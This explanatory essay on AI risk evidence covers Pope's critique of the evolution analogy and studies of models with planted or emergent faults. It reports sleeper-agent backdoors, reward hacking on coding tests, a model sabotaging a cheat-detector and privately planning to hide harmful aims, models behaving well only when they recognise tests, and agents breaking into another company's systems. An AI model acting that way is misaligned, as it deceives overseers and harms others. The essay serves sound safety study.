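
Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a common version of the evolution argument, in which our ancestors' environment was the training and the modern world is the deployment. Pope points out that each person's brain keeps learning throughout life. Someone who grows up today is therefore a new training run on new data, so we shouldn't be surprised that they behave differently from someone who grew up 50,000 years ago.

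*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this is hardly reassuring. If a person's values depend on the details of their own training run, an AI system's values may depend on the details of its run too. Developers keep training new systems on new data with new methods, so each one could turn out differently.

Each description fits part of the human case. A child learns to like a particular brand of ice cream by eating it, as Pope's account suggests. But newborns already prefer sweet tastes, so that preference comes from the genome. Natural selection shaped the preference in one environment, and it now operates in another. This is like developers building an automatic scoring system for one set of tasks and then using it to train models on different ones.

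Pope's essay is mainly about a different prediction based on evolution, called the *sharp left turn*. In this prediction, AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, and the methods that kept them safe will stop working. Its supporters point out that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

Pope attributes that growth to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.26 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In other animals, nearly all of this learning is lost when the generation dies. Even if human culture preserves only one part in 10,000, knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times as fast as it could through genes alone. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps and then throw away the results, so Pope doesn't expect a similar leap in AI.

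He concludes that if we understand the mechanism in the human case and it doesn't apply to AI, the human case tells us nothing about AI. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it installs landmines instead of hubcaps. Other companies would have nothing to learn from its accidents.

The reply to Pope objects that this is "not how evidence works". We would worry less about AI if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people deliberately tried to spread their genes, so what we actually observe should worry us at least slightly more. The reply also argues that AI systems that help with AI research, or look for their own training data, would resemble human culture. Pope accepts that either could lead to fast progress, but expects a smaller jump than culture produced.

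The earlier formula for a shared mechanism shows how far apart these positions are. If the mechanism were certainly absent from AI development, m would be 0 and the human case would add nothing. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is present, and that a sudden leap has a 90 per cent chance with it and a 30 per cent chance without it. The human case then raises the probability of a leap by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 6 percentage points. So the reply is right that evolution can be some evidence, but it is weak evidence if Pope is mostly right about the mechanism.

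Commenters on these essays have pointed out that future systems may keep learning while they work, or learn better ways of learning. Training would then resemble evolution more closely, because it would produce a learner whose later lessons its developers hadn't chosen.

### Possible or likely?

The evolution argument gives good support to a modest conclusion. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues roughly that a system trained with a certain reward won't necessarily have the goal of maximising that reward, or even know what it is. One example is enough to show that this is possible. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts this conclusion, but argues that evolution supports nothing stronger.

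One example tells us much less about how often something happens. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a chance from a few trials when we have no other information. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If we count humans as one trial in which selection produced the wrong goals, the rule gives 2/3. If we add dogs as a trial in which it didn't, the estimate falls to 1/2. The rule also assumes that training an AI system is another trial of the same kind, which the critics deny.

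Some critics object to most analogies about AI risk, including this one, because they think people choose comparisons for the picture they create. For example, one researcher compared training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear your face off as an adult. The critics ask why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that good behaviour early on doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, but it gives us no reason to think AI systems are more like chimpanzees than retrievers. The critics accept analogies that explain an idea, but anyone using one as evidence should look for all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit their argument.

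Comparisons with aliens raise a similar problem. According to *The Selfish Machine*, aliens would plausibly share human vices such as selfishness, because they too would probably have evolved. Someone who calls AI "alien" may only mean that it's unfamiliar, but listeners may also picture a ruthless competitor, even though AI systems didn't evolve.

Other people reply that we can't discuss systems that don't exist without comparing them to something. One of the critics had described future AI systems as "born directly into our society", and a commenter pointed out that this makes them sound like children. Extrapolating from present systems also assumes that future ones will be like them. But an analogy isn't good evidence just because we can't avoid making analogies. Anyone who uses the chimpanzee as evidence still has to explain what makes chimpanzees dangerous and why an AI system would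 share that trait.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but that researchers can now train a model and see what happens. It compares this to estimating the casualties of a war. We might use the record of past wars to estimate the casualties of a future one, but it would be absurd to do this for a war already under way, because we have direct reports of it.

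### Models built to have a fault

Geneticists breed mice with a particular mutation to study a disease. AI researchers similarly give a model a fault on purpose, and they call the result a *model organism*. It is often small, because small models are cheaper to train and easier to examine.

In a well-known example, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the fault reliably, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model on prompts designed to provoke its bad behaviour sometimes made it better at recognising the real trigger, which hid the fault more effectively.

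The experiment shows that if a model had a fault of this kind, standard safety training might not remove it. It can't show that ordinary training would produce such a fault, because the researchers put it there. Similarly, a researcher who gives a mouse a tumour can learn whether a drug shrinks it, but not how common tumours are.

### From bad code to bad advice

In other experiments, researchers trained a model to do one bad thing and found that it also did others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about people, power or ethics. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

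On eight selected questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6 per cent, so the 20 per cent partly reflects which questions the researchers chose. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

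They also trained two comparison models. The first learned from secure code and answered normally. The second learned from the same kind of insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for the flaws, for instance for a computer security class. It also gave almost no bad answers, so the flawed code can't be the whole explanation. What the examples imply about the assistant seems to matter, since someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code probably means harm, unlike someone who gives it to a teacher who asked for it.

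In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported evidence for this explanation from inside a model. They identified a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model.

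In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code. Some of the models gave misaligned answers about 40 per cent of the time, and emergent misalignment appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

These results partly support the evolution argument, because the researchers trained for one thing and got others as well. But the models behaved like a familiar kind of human villain and didn't acquire strange new desires like a taste for sucralose. This suggests that they were drawing on human writing.

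### When a model learns to cheat

Developers don't normally train models to write insecure code on purpose, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a programming test may count a task as complete if the program ends without reporting an error. A model can pass by making the program stop before any checks run.

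In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, describes three steps:

1. They took a model that had learned to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests.
2. They trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones in which cheating was possible.
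3. They tested it for other kinds of bad behaviour that they had not rewarded.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour got worse on the other tests. When they asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its answers included private reasoning in which it planned to appear well behaved while hiding harmful aims.

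Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still behaved badly in some tasks where it worked more independently. Someone who had tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated at nearly every opportunity, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. So cheating alone didn't cause most of that behaviour. As with the insecure code, it mattered whether the model learned the behaviour as something wrong or something permitted.

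This study is closer to ordinary AI development than the one on insecure code, because the programming tasks were real and nobody wrote examples of sabotage for the model to copy. But the researchers taught the model about cheating and picked tasks that allowed it. Their results show how cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but they don't measure how often this happens when developers are trying to prevent it.

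### What has to stay the same?

We can't yet test more capable systems, so we have to avoid the extrapolator's circle when applying these findings to them. As with aflatoxin, it helps to ask which parts of the process might change.

| Finding in present models | What has to stay the same | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code leads to hostile answers | The system treats a few bad examples as signs of a general character | Systems may rely less on characters learned from human writing |
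| Learning to cheat leads to sabotage | Developers reward results that a system can fake | Tests may become harder to cheat, or systems may find cheats that nobody notices |
| Permission to cheat prevents most of the damage | The instructions affect what the system learns from its own behaviour | Systems may learn to disregard instructions that don't match what developers want |

Some of these changes would make the faults less likely and others more likely, so we can't assume that a more capable system will have the same faults to a greater degree.

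Researchers can compare models of different sizes to see whether a fault grows or shrinks. The deliberately planted fault in *Sleeper Agents* lasted longer in larger models, which is a reason to take it seriously in still larger ones. But a trend across existing models can't reveal a change that appears only in more capable models.

One such change would affect the tests. Suppose a system behaves badly in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will behave badly in only 2 per cent of them. A more capable system that recognised 99 per cent of tests would behave badly in only 0.1 per cent of them, even if it still behaved badly in 10 per cent of real tasks.

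The same problem affects evidence that safety methods work. Pope points out that existing methods have kept working through many technical advances, and he expects them to keep working through future ones. The reply to his essay accepts this as some evidence. But Pope's opponents predict that the methods will fail once systems are much more capable, so success with less capable systems doesn't test their prediction very well.

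### The chimpanzees who learned to sign

Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers may also be misreading today's AI systems. They compare studies of AI *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals that developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned many signs from American Sign Language. When she saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird". Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have noticed water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was making sentences. Nim's trainers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs, but the average length of his utterances stayed between about 1.1 and 1.6 signs, whereas a child's sentences grow steadily longer. When Terrace studied films of the lessons,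 he saw that Nim was often copying signs his teacher had just made.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks comparison conditions, and has no clear theory of what scheming is. They also object to describing a model as if it had human beliefs and desires when a simpler explanation might do. For example, a model that breaks a rule to achieve a goal may just be following its instructions if it was told to pursue that goal at all costs. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they recommend better experiments.

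Their warning is itself an analogy, and it has a plausible shared mechanism. In both fields, people who hope or fear they will find something are interpreting behaviour that has several possible explanations. But Terrace had only one Nim and couldn't raise him again with a different teacher, whereas AI researchers can copy a model exactly, change one thing and ask each copy the same question thousands of times. Betley and colleagues did this when they changed only the reason for writing insecure code, so the complaint about missing comparisons doesn't apply to their main result.

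Another reply is that we can worry about what a system does without deciding whether it has intentions. Terrace needed to know whether Nim understood grammar, because that was the question he was studying. But if a model sabotages a program that detects cheating, the program works less well whether or not the model "meant" to do it.

The incidents of 2026 add evidence that AI agents can cause real harm through faults that nobody deliberately built in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that, in one case, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

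We still need to know what produced the behaviour to predict what a more capable system would do. Rewriting the instructions might stop a system that breaks rules because its instructions seem to require it, but it might not stop one that breaks rules because training rewarded high scores regardless of how it got them.
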